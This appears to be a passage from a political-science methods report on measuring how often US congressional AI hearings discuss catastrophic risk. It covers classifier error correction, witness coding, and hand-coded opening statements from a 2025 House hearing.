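In the cryptocurrency study, the language model labelled 23.9 percent of posts as promotional, but the corrected figure was 15.0 percent. Most of the false positives were excited market commentary, such as a claim that Bitcoin could make you a millionaire, which the human coders did not regard as a call to action. A model that coded hearings might similarly mistake phrases such as "Manhattan Project" or "arms race" for concern about catastrophe. The correction also depended on which human answers were used. The corrected share of educational posts was 19.5 percent using the coders'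 agreed answers, 12.7 percent using only the first coder's and 24.0 percent using only the second's.

Small errors in the formula's inputs can change the result substantially. If the specificity in the invented example were 0.97 instead of 0.95, the corrected share would be nearly 12 percent, and at 0.93 it would be under 7. Estimating specificity to within about two percentage points takes trusted answers for nearly 500 turns that do not express concern. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction can become useless with a poor coder, because the denominator approaches zero and magnifies small errors. The formula can also return a negative share. With the original rates, an observed 4 percent becomes about minus 1 percent, which in practice means that the coder cannot tell the category from noise.

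Error rates may also differ between types of hearing and between years. A model that does well on Senate hearings about AI safety could do much worse on a hearing about farm technology, where "control" usually refers to pests. It could also do worse in 2026 than in 2023 if witnesses have changed their vocabulary, and that change could then be mistaken for a change in their concerns. The trusted sample should therefore include passages from every year and type of hearing in the study, with separate error rates for each year if there are enough passages.

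### More mentions, smaller share

Even if every statement is coded correctly, researchers must still decide whether to report the number of hearings that mention catastrophe or their share of all AI hearings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Congress held 30 AI hearings in one year and catastrophe came up in 15 of them. Two years later it held 120, and catastrophe came up in 30. The number doubled, but the share fell from 50 percent to 25 percent.

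Counting turns could give a third answer. Suppose every hearing has 150 turns, and each hearing with any catastrophic concern had 20 turns expressing it in the first year but only four in the later one. Those turns would fall from 300 to 120, and from almost 7 percent of all turns to less than 1 percent. Someone could then truthfully write either that twice as many hearings now discuss catastrophe or that it has almost disappeared from the conversation.

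The count of hearings is a rough guide to how often legislators encounter the subject of catastrophic risk. A senator who hears a warning about engineered pathogens has still heard it, however many hearings other committees hold on AI in schools. The share shows how much of Congress's attention to AI goes to catastrophe. It can fall even if no one has lost interest, because AI has spread into more areas of life and more committees now hold hearings on it.

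The choice of denominator can make the same subject look dominant or negligible. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) analysed about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Speeches about AI's effects on work became more common over the period, but still made up less than 1 percent of the total in 2026. Of the policy responses proposed in those speeches, 55.2 percent were about enabling and investing in AI. Quoting only the 55.2 percent might give the impression that this subject dominates parliamentary debate. A study of hearings would make the same mistake if it reported catastrophe's share of all the risks witnesses named and let readers take it for a share of everything witnesses said.

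## Who is invited to testify before Congress?

A change in who testifies can look like a change of opinion, so researchers have to code who the witnesses are as well as what they say.

### Coding a witness

A useful record of each witness includes their current employer and its sector, any past employer with a stake in AI, and the party that invited them.

A witness's employer is easy to find. *Rogue AI* (2026), the Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs' official page for a 30 September 2026 hearing on AI agents that hack other people's systems, lists witnesses' names, job titles and organisations. The Congressional Hearing Database records the same details for thousands of witnesses, though its entries need cleaning (one gives the employer as "anderbilt Policy Accelerator"). Neither source records witnesses' sectors or which party invited them.

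*How Are Politicians Informed?*, a political science paper by Ban, Park and You, has the most ambitious scheme for classifying witnesses by sector. It covers 755,540 witnesses from 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018. They matched the witnesses' employers to a list of about a million organisations, cleaned the results by hand, and sorted them into 18 types. Federal officials made up 25 percent of the witnesses whose affiliation was known, corporations 9 percent, and universities and think tanks together 8 percent.

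These types are too broad for a study of AI. They would group Bengio, a computer scientist who has called for a pause in AI development, with Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who wants a moratorium on state AI laws. They would also group OpenAI with Siemens. A study of catastrophic risk should at least separate the developers of the most advanced models from other companies, and organisations that work on AI safety from other nonprofits.

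Past employers matter when classifying witnesses because some of the industry's sharpest critics used to work in it. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told senators that his job at OpenAI had included forecasting the future of AI, and that he resigned partly because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. He now runs a small research nonprofit, but counting past employers would put him in the tech industry category with Sam Altman, who heads the company he came to warn about. Listing past employers in a separate column is better than merging them into one "industry" total.

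The hardest detail to find is which party invited a witness. Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025), a law firm's summary, labels three witnesses at a House Judiciary subcommittee hearing in September 2025 as Republican, and all three wanted federal law to override state AI rules. The R Street Institute's *Pro-industry witnesses warn against regulatory ‘squeeze’ on AI innovation* mentions an unnamed "witness for Democrats" at a House hearing in May 2025. The other three witnesses came from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a venture capital firm and R Street itself, so this was almost certainly Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of big technology companies. Where there is no such clue, the coder should enter "unknown". Guessing the inviting party from the testimony would make it impossible to test whether the parties invite people who say different things.

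Many of the best-known AI witnesses fit two categories. Gary Marcus testified in 2023 as a professor emeritus at New York University, but he had also founded a machine-learning company that Uber bought. Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal and a pioneer of modern AI, had co-founded the company Element AI. Leach codes both men as academia and tech industry. She codes Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research centre when she testified in 2024, as academia and formerly tech industry. Toner had been on OpenAI's board until November 2023, when the board briefly removed Altman as chief executive.

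Witnesses labelled "industry" do not always speak for the industry. Marcus, for example, has spent years criticising the big AI companies, and Bengio signed an open letter in March 2023 asking all AI labs to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Toner's job title doesn't show why she was invited. Her hearing was called "Insiders' Perspectives", and senators surely wanted to hear from her because of her time at OpenAI.

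The number of witnesses also differs from the number of appearances, because some people testify more than once. Thierer testified at both the May 2025 hearing and the House Judiciary hearing that September. Nicol Turner Lee spoke at two House hearings that month, according to Akin Gump.

Finally, witness lists leave out people who turned the committee down. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired the September 2026 hearing, invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI said the invitation arrived the Friday before the Wednesday hearing. Someone who saw only the final list might conclude that Hawley had no interest in hearing from OpenAI.

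### Leach's study of the "Oversight of AI" hearings

Leach studied six hearings that the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held in 2023 and 2024, when Democrats had the Senate majority. The hearings covered rules for AI, principles for regulation, legislation, journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders. Twenty-one people testified, and the recordings total 15 hours.

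She began with a table of the witnesses, their affiliations and the interests they represented. She then grouped her coded statements into themes. Finally, she wrote a series of memos on what shared understandings of AI come up in these hearings, and found three.

One belief is that AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman told senators that his company hoped to build tools that would help address climate change and cure cancer, but added that current systems could not do so. Leach argues that senators repeated these hopes without the caveats. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, spoke of "enormously productive uses" that included curing cancer. People outside industry also held this belief. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, estimated that AI matching human abilities would be worth at least $14 quadrillion. In Leach's view, promises on this scale make present harms,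 such as scams aimed at older people, seem acceptable in exchange for the benefits.

Another belief is that AI is inevitable. William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said the genie was already out of the bottle. Blumenthal said he did not expect a pause, and compared AI development to a gold rush with very few law enforcers. Leach thinks this belief makes legislators' work easier, because they don't have to solve a problem that nobody could have prevented.

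The last is what she calls AI nationalism, the belief that American companies are building technology that carries American values and protects the country's position. Rijul Gupta, who runs a deepfake-detection company, contrasted America's market-driven approach with China's state-driven one and warned senators against copying Chinese rules. Chris Coons, a Democratic senator, worried that China was building AI to reinforce the Communist Party's values, and wanted AI to strengthen open markets and democracy.

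Leach says that the participants "overwhelmingly" represent the technology industry. She counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants and refers readers to her appendix, but the appendix and her methods section both give a total of 21 witnesses. Leaving out whole hearings can't explain the difference, because each had three or four witnesses. Omitting one would leave 17 or 18, and omitting two would leave at most 15. A recount using the appendix's categories gives these results.

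| Who counts as tech industry | Witnesses | Share of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Only people whose sole category is tech industry | 8 | 38% |
| Anyone with a current tie (adds Marcus, Bengio and Margaret Mitchell) | 11 | 52% |
| Anyone with a current or former tie (adds Toner and William Saunders) | 13 | 62% |

The broadest rule gives almost the same share as ten of sixteen, but it counts Saunders, who had left OpenAI and become a critic of it, the same way as Altman. Its result also depends on how much the coder knows about each witness's career. The appendix lists David Evan Harris, another of the "insiders", as academia and formerly civil society. Harris had worked at Meta, so a coder who checked would count 14. Under the strictest rule, the tech industry is still the largest group, but most witnesses come from elsewhere.

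Leach did not code for catastrophic risk, so her study is less informative about it than its subject might suggest. She does quote Altman's fear of doing significant harm and Blumenthal's remark that "superhuman AI" might be only a couple of years away, but she uses such statements to show that neither man would consider slowing down. Her quotations are examples she judged representative, so they can't show how often anyone said such things. Russell, for example, appears in the section on benefits because of his $14 quadrillion figure, although he had signed the same letter as Bengio.

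All six hearings also came from one subcommittee, and two of them were on journalism and election deepfakes, where extinction was unlikely to come up much. Leach writes as a critic of the industry. She describes AI as "frequently harmful" and looked specifically for narratives that serve the companies' interests. That is a legitimate project, and readers can check the quotations, but a researcher who started with different questions would probably have found other themes in the same 15 hours.

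### How committees choose

Ban and colleagues tried to explain how committees choose witnesses, which Leach did not examine. They start with the chair, who has the final say over invitations. In a summary of their later book, *How Congress Gathers Information* (2025), they write that legislators strategically choose witnesses whose views suit their goals.

Who is invited depends partly on whether the committee is considering a bill. Ban and colleagues found that in House hearings on legislation, committees invited more federal officials, academics, think-tank staff and corporate witnesses when no bill was attached. When there was a bill, they invited a wider mix, with more people from labour unions, trade associations and membership groups. Ban and colleagues suggest that committees want expertise while they are still learning, and later want to know who will support or oppose the bill. If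 the same pattern holds for AI, the proportion of researchers on panels should drop as Congress moves from exploring the subject to considering particular bills. Researchers have given many of the warnings about catastrophe, so those warnings might also become less common at hearings when Congress is preparing to act on them.

Party control also affects who testifies. When the president's party did not control the House, the share of federal officials among witnesses fell by 2.6 percentage points and the share from universities and think tanks rose by about 2. The effect on officials was concentrated in the issues that the president talked about most. On panels of four, a rise of two percentage points adds roughly one researcher every dozen hearings, which could hardly cause a large change in how much witnesses talk about catastrophe.

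Committees also need staff who know which experts to invite. In 1995 a new Republican majority in the House abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on science and technology. Ban and colleagues compared the two House committees that had relied on it most with the others. In those two, the proportion of witnesses from universities and think tanks fell by at least 24 percent. Without the office's staff, the committees seem to have had more trouble finding suitable witnesses, which would explain why they didn't call more outside experts to replace the ones they had lost.

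The choice of witness may change the information that Congress receives. Ban and colleagues counted words that suggest analysis in House transcripts from 1997 to 2016. Federal officials and researchers used the highest proportion of these words, and private citizens and religious groups used the lowest. The gap between officials and citizens was about 32 words in a typical testimony of 1,923. This measure is crude, and a witness could discuss catastrophic risk using many or few of these words. Ban and colleagues also report that different types of witness covered different topics at hearings on the same issue, which is more relevant to this report.

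Adding researchers to a panel does not always make the discussion more serious. Ban, Park and You, in *Scientists in Congress*, used hearing transcripts from 1997 to 2018 to study how legislators questioned witnesses from universities and think tanks. Members of both parties grandstanded more with these witnesses than with others. Republicans did so more than Democrats and engaged less with the witnesses' analysis, especially when the witness came from a university. A professor who warns about losing control of AI may therefore prompt many speaking turns on the subject but few real questions.

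All this evidence predates the AI hearings, and at least one recent panel does not fit it. In June 2026, Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers, so the research would predict more federal officials among the witnesses. The panel listed in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) had no federal officials. It included a Google executive, the head of an industry body founded by leading AI developers, and the chief executive of a security company. The House Committee on Homeland Security Democrats (2026) complained that proper oversight requires hearing directly from the executive branch.

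### Four panels from 2025 and 2026

Official witness lists make it possible to check how many people on recent panels had already warned about catastrophe when the committee invited them. The table covers four hearings. Two are the 2025 hearings described earlier, by the House China committee and a House Oversight subcommittee, and the third is Hawley's. The fourth, announced in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Not If, But When*, will take place on 10 December 2026 and deals with AI, encryption and preparations for a major cyber incident.

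The middle column counts people who had personally published, signed or delivered a warning. The last column adds the heads of organisations that test AI systems for dangerous abilities or behaviour.

| Hearing | Witnesses | Had warned personally | Including heads of testing organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| House China committee, June 2025 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| House Oversight subcommittee, September 2025 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
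| Senate "Rogue AI", September 2026 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| House "Not If, But When", December 2026 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 4 | 6 |

The four people are Jack Clark, Mark Beall, Samuel Hammond and Kokotajlo. Clark told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI that helps people understand biology might also help them build biological weapons. Beall co-wrote a 2024 report, commissioned by the State Department, that warned about loss of control. Hammond argued in 2023 that the threat from AI was big enough to need a safety programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Kokotajlo signed a 2024 open letter that named human extinction as a possible result of losing control of AI. The last column adds Chris Painter of METR and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research. These figures are minimums, since a full search of what the other nine had written or said could only raise them.

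At least six of Leach's 21 witnesses pass the same test. Bengio, Russell and Marcus had signed the pause letter, which included the question of whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. Altman had written in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had signed a May 2023 statement about the risk of extinction from AI, and Saunders had signed the same letter as Kokotajlo.

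That works out at 29 percent of witnesses in 2023 and 2024, against 27 percent in the four later hearings (or 40 percent with the testing organisations). Four hand-picked hearings can't show whether the share has changed, and the result depends heavily on which hearings are included. Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026) describes a March 2026 hearing titled "Less Hype, More Help". Its witnesses came from a medical AI company, a robotics company, Siemens and the Brookings Institution, and none is known for warning about catastrophe. If that hearing replaced Hawley's in the table, the total would be three of 14, or 21 percent.

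Hawley's panel is a reason not to explain witness lists by party alone. He is a Republican, but Roll Call notes that his support for new regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. He held the hearing in a subcommittee for disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census, whose only obvious connection to rogue AI is that he chairs it. Another Republican chair would probably have invited different witnesses or held no hearing on the subject.

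### Does the witness list decide what gets discussed?

The chair of a hearing normally controls both the subject and most of the invitations. Even when House rules give the minority its own day of witnesses, the committee need not allow testimony that strays from the announced subject, according to the Congressional Research Service. People who follow hearings often say that whoever picks the witnesses decides what the hearing will be about, and the "Less Hype, More Help" hearing seems to support this. The panel was full of people with useful products to describe, and the discussion that Legis1 reports was about hospitals, factories, robots and access to government data. But the choice of subject could also explain that discussion, and one hearing cannot show which of the two mattered.

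Several industry witnesses have talked about disasters that their own products might cause. Altman told senators about his worst fears in 2023, and Clark raised both loss of control and biological weapons in his opening statement in June 2025. Companies may have their own reasons for giving such warnings, since calling a technology very dangerous also implies that it is very powerful. Whatever their motives, a coder can't assume that more industry witnesses means less talk of catastrophe.

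Members often choose their subjects independently of the witness panel. At the May 2023 hearing, Blumenthal raised extinction by reading Altman one of Altman's own sentences from 2015. In June 2025, Raja Krishnamoorthi described machines escaping human control before any witness had spoken. None of the five witnesses at Hawley's hearing was a China specialist, but Republican senators repeatedly raised competition with China. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that Democrats also discussed it.

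Leach's own examples also don't fit well with the idea that senators take their language from industry witnesses. She quotes Dally on the genie and the bottle, then says that Senator Cory Booker "invokes the same metaphor". But Booker used it at the first hearing, in May 2023, and Dally did not testify until the third, in September. She also says that senators took up AI nationalism after industry representatives had presented it, and gives Coons as an example. Coons also spoke at the first hearing, before Dally and Gupta gave the testimony she quotes. (The paper dates one of Dally's remarks to the first hearing, but its appendix lists him only at the third.) The senators may have picked up these ideas from other witnesses or from the news, but not from the testimony that Leach compares with their remarks.

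Witnesses seem to influence how members understand a danger more than whether it comes up. Tokuda and Johnson both built on Beall's testimony in June 2025, for instance, though Johnson turned it into a warning about losing to China. At a hearing on AI-enabled cyber incidents on 2 December 2026, two witnesses presented the same events very differently. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, wanted compulsory testing of the most powerful models for dangerous cyber abilities. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another nonprofit, said that the recent hacks by AI agents traced back to human decisions, since people had designed the test environments and started and supervised the runs. A panel made up only of witnesses who shared Chilson's view would still have discussed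 the hacks, but a coder would have found much less concern about loss of control.

Events outside the hearing room also influence members. Sarah West of the AI Now Institute attributed the friendly tone of Altman's 2023 hearing partly to private events, such as a dinner he had held with lawmakers. West is a critic of the industry, and her institute has since provided witnesses of its own, but the dinner shows that members can hear from witnesses before a hearing. They can also hear warnings about AI in private. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reported plans for a closed session on 16 September 2026 with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and two other speakers. The session was planned for two weeks before Hawley's hearing, so a senator who raised loss of control there "unprompted" might have heard about it at the briefing.

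A proper test would record who raised each subject first, and whether they did so in an opening statement or in reply to someone else, and would follow the same members across hearings. The witness list matters a great deal if a senator talks about extinction only when someone like Kokotajlo is on the panel, and much less if the senator also raises it with other witnesses, such as robotics companies. Members usually have the written testimony before the hearing starts, so even an opening statement may be a response to a witness. The clearest evidence that members raise catastrophe on their own initiative would be cases where they bring it up and nothing in that day's written testimony mentions it.

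## How often does catastrophe come up beside jobs, bias, China and innovation?

No one has published a count of all eight subjects across the AI hearings since 2023. Researchers have counted some of the subjects in floor speeches and tweets, and others have read hearings closely without counting. Together with transcripts and summaries of individual hearings, their work supports a rough ranking for 2025 and early 2026. China and innovation came up far more than catastrophe at general hearings on AI, though no one can yet give a reliable percentage for the gap.

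### Counts from speeches and tweets

Suter, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *When Politicians Talk AI*, compared how legislators in the US Congress, the European Parliament, and the parliaments of Singapore and Switzerland discussed AI between 2014 and 2024. They used software to find patterns in the speeches and also read some of the material closely. Talk of AI rose steeply in all four after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and concerns about ethics and regulation drove most of the rise. Members of Congress stood out for emphasising defence. Singapore's politicians linked AI to economic innovation and the workforce, and the European Parliament concentrated on ethical governance.

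Their abstract refers to "parliamentary debates", and the abstract of the conference version by Suter and colleagues refers to "official parliamentary speech transcripts". Neither mentions committees or witnesses, which suggests floor speeches but doesn't rule out hearings. Neither lists catastrophe as a frame. A senator's warning about losing control of AI could have gone under ethics, regulation or defence, so the surge after ChatGPT might include a lot of concern about catastrophe or almost none. The finding about defence compares Congress with three other legislatures. None of them oversees a military on the American scale, so defence could stand out in Congress without being the main topic when its members discussed AI.

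The best numbers on jobs come from Chueri and Törnberg. They searched floor speeches, mostly from lower houses, for a deliberately broad list of words about AI and automation, then used a language model to pick out the speeches that connected the technology with work. Across the 33 parliaments they studied, speeches that matched the search rose from 1.06 percent of all speeches in 2023 to 1.70 percent in the first four months of 2026. The share of those that dealt with work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 percent. Multiplying the two shares gives the proportion of all speeches that connected the technology with work, which roughly tripled from about 0.2 to nearly 0.6 percent.

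Chueri and Törnberg define work more broadly than the hearings codebook defines jobs. Of the 5,317 speeches they kept, 3,076 (58 percent) tied AI directly to topics such as employment, wages or skills. The rest made a looser connection, for example through productivity, and many of those would count as innovation under the hearings codebook. American speeches also leaned strongly towards presenting AI as an opportunity for workers, so more talk about jobs does not necessarily mean more worry about them. Nor does it necessarily mean less talk about catastrophe, since a single speech can raise both. Chueri and Törnberg had no category for catastrophe, so they did not measure how often that happened.

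Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, looked for three frames in tweets and newspaper articles from 2017 to 2019, before ChatGPT was released. The innovation frame covered economic growth and productivity, and the competition frame was mostly about losing to China. The ethics frame covered bias, transparency, human rights and safety, among other things. Software assigned a frame whenever a text contained one of its keywords, so one text could have all three. The percentages below are calculated from Schiff's counts.

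| Texts about AI, 2017–2019 | Number | Ethics | Innovation | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets by the public | 4,895,518 | 5% | 19% | 4% |
| Tweets by members of Congress | 1,477 | 28% | 28% | 13% |
| *New York Times* articles | 5,773 | 68% | 90% | 69% |

The averages for Congress don't show how quickly the topics changed. Over the three years, the share of members' AI tweets about ethics grew from almost nothing to about half, and the share about competition grew to about a quarter from a similar start. These shares are based on only 1,477 tweets, though, which is fewer than ten a week for the whole of Congress.

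*New York Times* articles contained the competition frame about five times as often as members' tweets did. Much of that gap probably comes from length, because an article has hundreds of words in which a keyword can turn up and a tweet has at most 280 characters. Hearing transcripts are far longer than either, so counting the hearings that contain a keyword would be misleading, because nearly all of them would contain keywords for ethics, innovation and competition.

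Because Schiff's ethics frame included "safety", any early concern about catastrophe would also have been counted as ethics. Schiff notes that a separate "AI safety" frame has become popular in recent years, as the creation of a government AI Safety Institute and a series of international summits suggest. A study of hearings since 2023 that reused the three older frames would miss this change.

*Who sets the AI Agenda?*, listed for a conference in April 2026, uses topic modelling on presidential speeches and congressional records. Topic modelling software doesn't use a codebook; it groups words that tend to appear together. It works well for finding big themes, but it may never produce a category for extinction, because it tends to merge rare subjects with more common ones.

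### What committees put on the agenda

The titles and summaries of hearings from 2025 and 2026 show more directly which subjects competed with catastrophe for attention. On 8 May 2025, the Senate Commerce Committee held "Winning the AI Race: Strengthening U.S. Capabilities in Computing and Innovation", with Sam Altman among the witnesses. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair, wanted to remove restraints on the AI supply chain, according to Adam Thierer's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (R Street Institute, 2025). Cruz and many other members called beating China a top priority. Altman told them that requiring government approval before a company releases an AI system would be "disastrous", and that complying with 50 sets of state rules would be very hard.

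A House Judiciary subcommittee also held a hearing on state rules that September. Akin Gump reports that the subcommittee's chair, Darrell Issa, described it as perhaps the last hearing before members began work on a bill. Thierer, one of the Republican witnesses, set out several ways for Congress to override the states. It could suspend state AI rules in general or override only particular kinds, such as those on algorithmic bias or "frontier" (most advanced) models.

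Catastrophe can be at stake in a hearing where nobody mentions it. Some state bills on frontier models exist largely because their sponsors fear disasters. One of them, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to guard against harms such as AI-aided biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. A witness who asks Congress to block "frontier model regulation" is taking a position on that kind of law, but coders following the codebook won't record a mention of catastrophe unless the witness also describes the danger. The same applies to bias, although the phrase "algorithmic bias rules" does contain the word.

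Summaries of other hearings from the period contain a similar mix. A post by the law firm Freshfields on six hearings from one month of 2025 reports that members were generally optimistic about AI's potential and worried about global competition, overregulation, and bias or misuse. *Congress Debates How to Build an AI-Ready America* (2026), from FABBS, a coalition of behavioural-science societies, describes two House hearings on 14 January 2026, one about students and workers and the other about the administration's AI Action Plan. The themes were education, workforce development and national competitiveness.

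Short news summaries of hearings are weak evidence that nobody talked about catastrophe. PYMNTS's *US House Panel Examines AI's Rapid Advances, Risks and Impacts* describes the House Oversight subcommittee's September 2025 hearing as weighing innovation against risks to jobs, privacy and national security. That fairly describes most of the hearing, but it omits Samuel Hammond's warning about AI values. A journalist summarizing a whole session in one sentence can easily leave out such a remark.

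The word "safety" is no more reliable as a sign that a hearing is about catastrophe. The Senate Commerce subcommittee's March 2026 hearing was titled "Less Hype, More Help: AI That Improves Safety, Productivity, and Care". The title presents AI as a way to make people safer. Legis1 calls it an AI safety hearing, but also says that it deliberately steered the debate away from doomsday scenarios. A researcher who searched for "safety" to find hearings about catastrophe would have wrongly included this one.

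Catastrophe seems to come up more freely in some less formal settings. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI. Angst and fears of 'destruction' followed* (2026), a press account from Rep. Min's office, reports that a House subcommittee's roundtable in April 2026 "took a turn toward the existential". Even there, members also raised everyday problems. James Walkinshaw, a Democrat, worried about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, and William Timmons, a Republican, asked about AI-made pornography that uses a real person's likeness. John McGuire, another Republican, feared that an AI system might stop American forces from using lethal force because it judged that immoral. Coders could disagree about whether McGuire's fear counts as loss of control, because he imagined a system overriding its users but, in the reported remark, did not say whether people could switch it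 off.

### Nine opening statements, coded

The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026) is the official transcript of a subcommittee hearing on 21 May 2025. The hearing is a useful example because its title covers both regulation and international competition, and its panel included a strong critic of the industry. A week before the hearing, the full committee had approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. The hearing opened with statements from five members and four witnesses. Two of the five members were absent, and colleagues read their statements aloud.

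The table applies the eight-subject codebook to all nine statements. One coder assigned the codes as an illustration and nobody has checked them independently, so the table separates clear codes from doubtful ones.

| Statement | Clear codes | Doubtful codes |
|---|---|---|
| Gus Bilirakis, Republican chair | China, innovation, jobs | None |
| Jan Schakowsky, senior Democrat | None | None |
| Lori Trahan, Democrat | None | Innovation |
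| Brett Guthrie, Republican (read by John Joyce) | Innovation | China |
| Frank Pallone, Democrat (read by Kim Schrier) | China | Jobs, bias |
| Sean Heather, U.S. Chamber of Commerce | China, innovation | None |
| Amba Kak, AI Now Institute | None | China, jobs, bias |
| Adam Thierer, R Street Institute | China, innovation | Jobs |
| Marc Bhargava, General Catalyst (venture capital) | China, innovation | None |

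China and innovation each have five clear codes, jobs has one, and bias has none. Adding the doubtful codes gives seven for China, six for innovation, four for jobs and two for bias. None of the four catastrophic subjects appears, even when doubtful codes are counted. The order is fairly secure for this hearing, except between China and innovation, but the figure for jobs depends almost entirely on how strict the coder is. The one clear code for jobs is Bilirakis's passing reference to AI as an industry key to American jobs. One doubtful code is Thierer's statement that the digital economy supported 8.9 million jobs in 2022, which was about the internet and computing in general.

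The doubtful codes for bias are Pallone's and Kak's. Pallone warned of "discriminatory decisions" but named no group they harm. Kak described software that cut the home care of 4,000 disabled people in Arkansas. The cuts harmed a vulnerable group, but everyone the software assessed may have been disabled, so it is unclear whether it treated disabled people worse than anyone else.

Three warnings were too general to count as catastrophic concern and belong on the separate list of unspecified warnings. Bilirakis said AI "can be weaponized" in the wrong hands, Heather mentioned the "misuse of powerful AI systems", and Bhargava said a complete absence of guardrails could lead to "real societal harm".

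What Schakowsky, Trahan and Kak said clearly fits none of the eight subjects, although all three spoke forcefully about the dangers of AI. Schakowsky was worried about scams. Trahan talked about privacy, children and the power of large technology companies. Kak began with a 14-year-old boy in Florida who killed himself after becoming attached to a chatbot. Eight of the nine statements mentioned the state-law ban or state AI laws more generally, which is more than mentioned any subject in the table, and five mentioned Europe's rules. An analyst who reported only the eight subjects would leave out most of what the critics said, and might wrongly conclude that the hearing was nearly all about China and innovation.

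Listokin (2026), in *Framing AI Regulation in Congress*, found a similar division in a wider set of material, the transcripts of hearings and floor debates on the ban in 2025. Republicans emphasised competitiveness and national security, and Democrats emphasised privacy, equity, child safety and objections to the way the ban was being passed. Her abstract contains no counts and does not mention catastrophe. She does report that the ban attracted relatively little sustained attention overall, so a hearing where almost every opening statement dealt with it was unusual. Jay Obernolte, a Republican member, said during the questions that the session had "kind of turned into a debate about the proposed moratorium".

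Finding no catastrophic concern in nine opening statements is only weak evidence that such concern is rare. Even if 28 percent of all opening statements at AI hearings expressed it, a random sample of nine would contain none about one time in 20. To be similarly confident that the true rate was below 5 percent, a researcher would need 59 statements with no such concern, or roughly seven hearings of this size. The sample would also have to be random, whereas this hearing was chosen deliberately. Because speakers at the same hearing address the same topic, their statements tend to be similar, so the researcher would want more than seven hearings.

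The coding also covers only what people said aloud. In the transcript's text file, a placeholder replaces each prepared statement, so someone who searched such files for "extinction" would miss most of the testimony without getting an error message.

Opening statements are also a poor guide to the questions that follow. Jobs, for example, got more attention later in the hearing. Bhargava told the Republican Cliff Bentz that AI could already automate 80 percent of bookkeeping and half of some call-centre work. He presented this as freeing people for harder tasks, so it counts under both jobs and innovation. Kak told Schakowsky that companies were using secret algorithms to depress wages. "Superintelligence" also came up when Kak expressed doubt about companies' promises that it would get past scientific hurdles, saying "we don't really know how".

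### Did the race with China become the dominant concern?

In mid-2025 Thierer wrote that the AI race with China was "now the dominant congressional concern" about the technology. He contrasted the Senate Judiciary subcommittee's hearing of 16 May 2023, where senators and witnesses proposed licences, audits and new regulators, with the Senate Commerce hearing two years later. He called the earlier debate "far more fear-based".

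He testified at three House hearings between April and June 2025, so he was well placed to notice a change. But he was also asking Congress to suspend state AI regulation, and one of his main reasons was the need to stay ahead of China. That reason carries more weight if members already see the race with China as their top concern, so his judgement is best read as that of a well-informed advocate.

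A Democrat chaired the first of the two hearings he compares, in a subcommittee responsible for privacy and technology law, and called it "Rules for Artificial Intelligence". A Republican chaired the second, in a committee responsible for commerce, and put "Winning the AI Race" in the title. These differences would probably have led members to talk more about China at the second hearing even if nobody's views had changed since 2023. It would be fairer to compare the same committee under both parties, or hearings with similar titles.

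Thierer's own notes from the three House hearings are less emphatic. In another R Street Institute article, he gave a key takeaway for each hearing, and only one was about China. On 8 April, it was that winning the "AI Cold War" had become a top concern. That hearing was about DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap and capable model had surprised American developers in January, so a focus on China was to be expected. On 21 May, the takeaway was members' growing worry about European and state regulation. On 5 June, it was the need to modernise the government's own computer systems, with some members concerned about privacy and security.

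The coded statements fit those notes. At the May hearing, more speakers mentioned state laws than China, and China mostly came up as a reason for or against regulating. Bilirakis warned that heavy rules might hand leadership to China. Guthrie, speaking for himself during the questions, objected to sending algorithms to a regulator for approval "while China is just turning them out". Thierer's claim is too strong for this hearing if "dominant" means the subject that takes up most of the time, but it is much more plausible if it means the argument that members expect to be most persuasive. Trahan, one of his opponents, took a similar view when she complained that people were using the "specter of competition from China" to justify a "full deregulatory agenda".

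The shift probably began well before 2025. In Schiff's data, competition was already the subject of about a quarter of members' AI tweets by the end of 2019. Public interest doesn't seem to have driven this. In weeks when the public tweeted unusually often about AI and competition, members' tweets on the same theme rose by about 4 percent, too little to distinguish from chance. The equivalent rise for innovation was about 20 percent. Schiff suggests that members may look to military and foreign-policy experts on competition, which would help explain why China was already a familiar theme when ChatGPT arrived.

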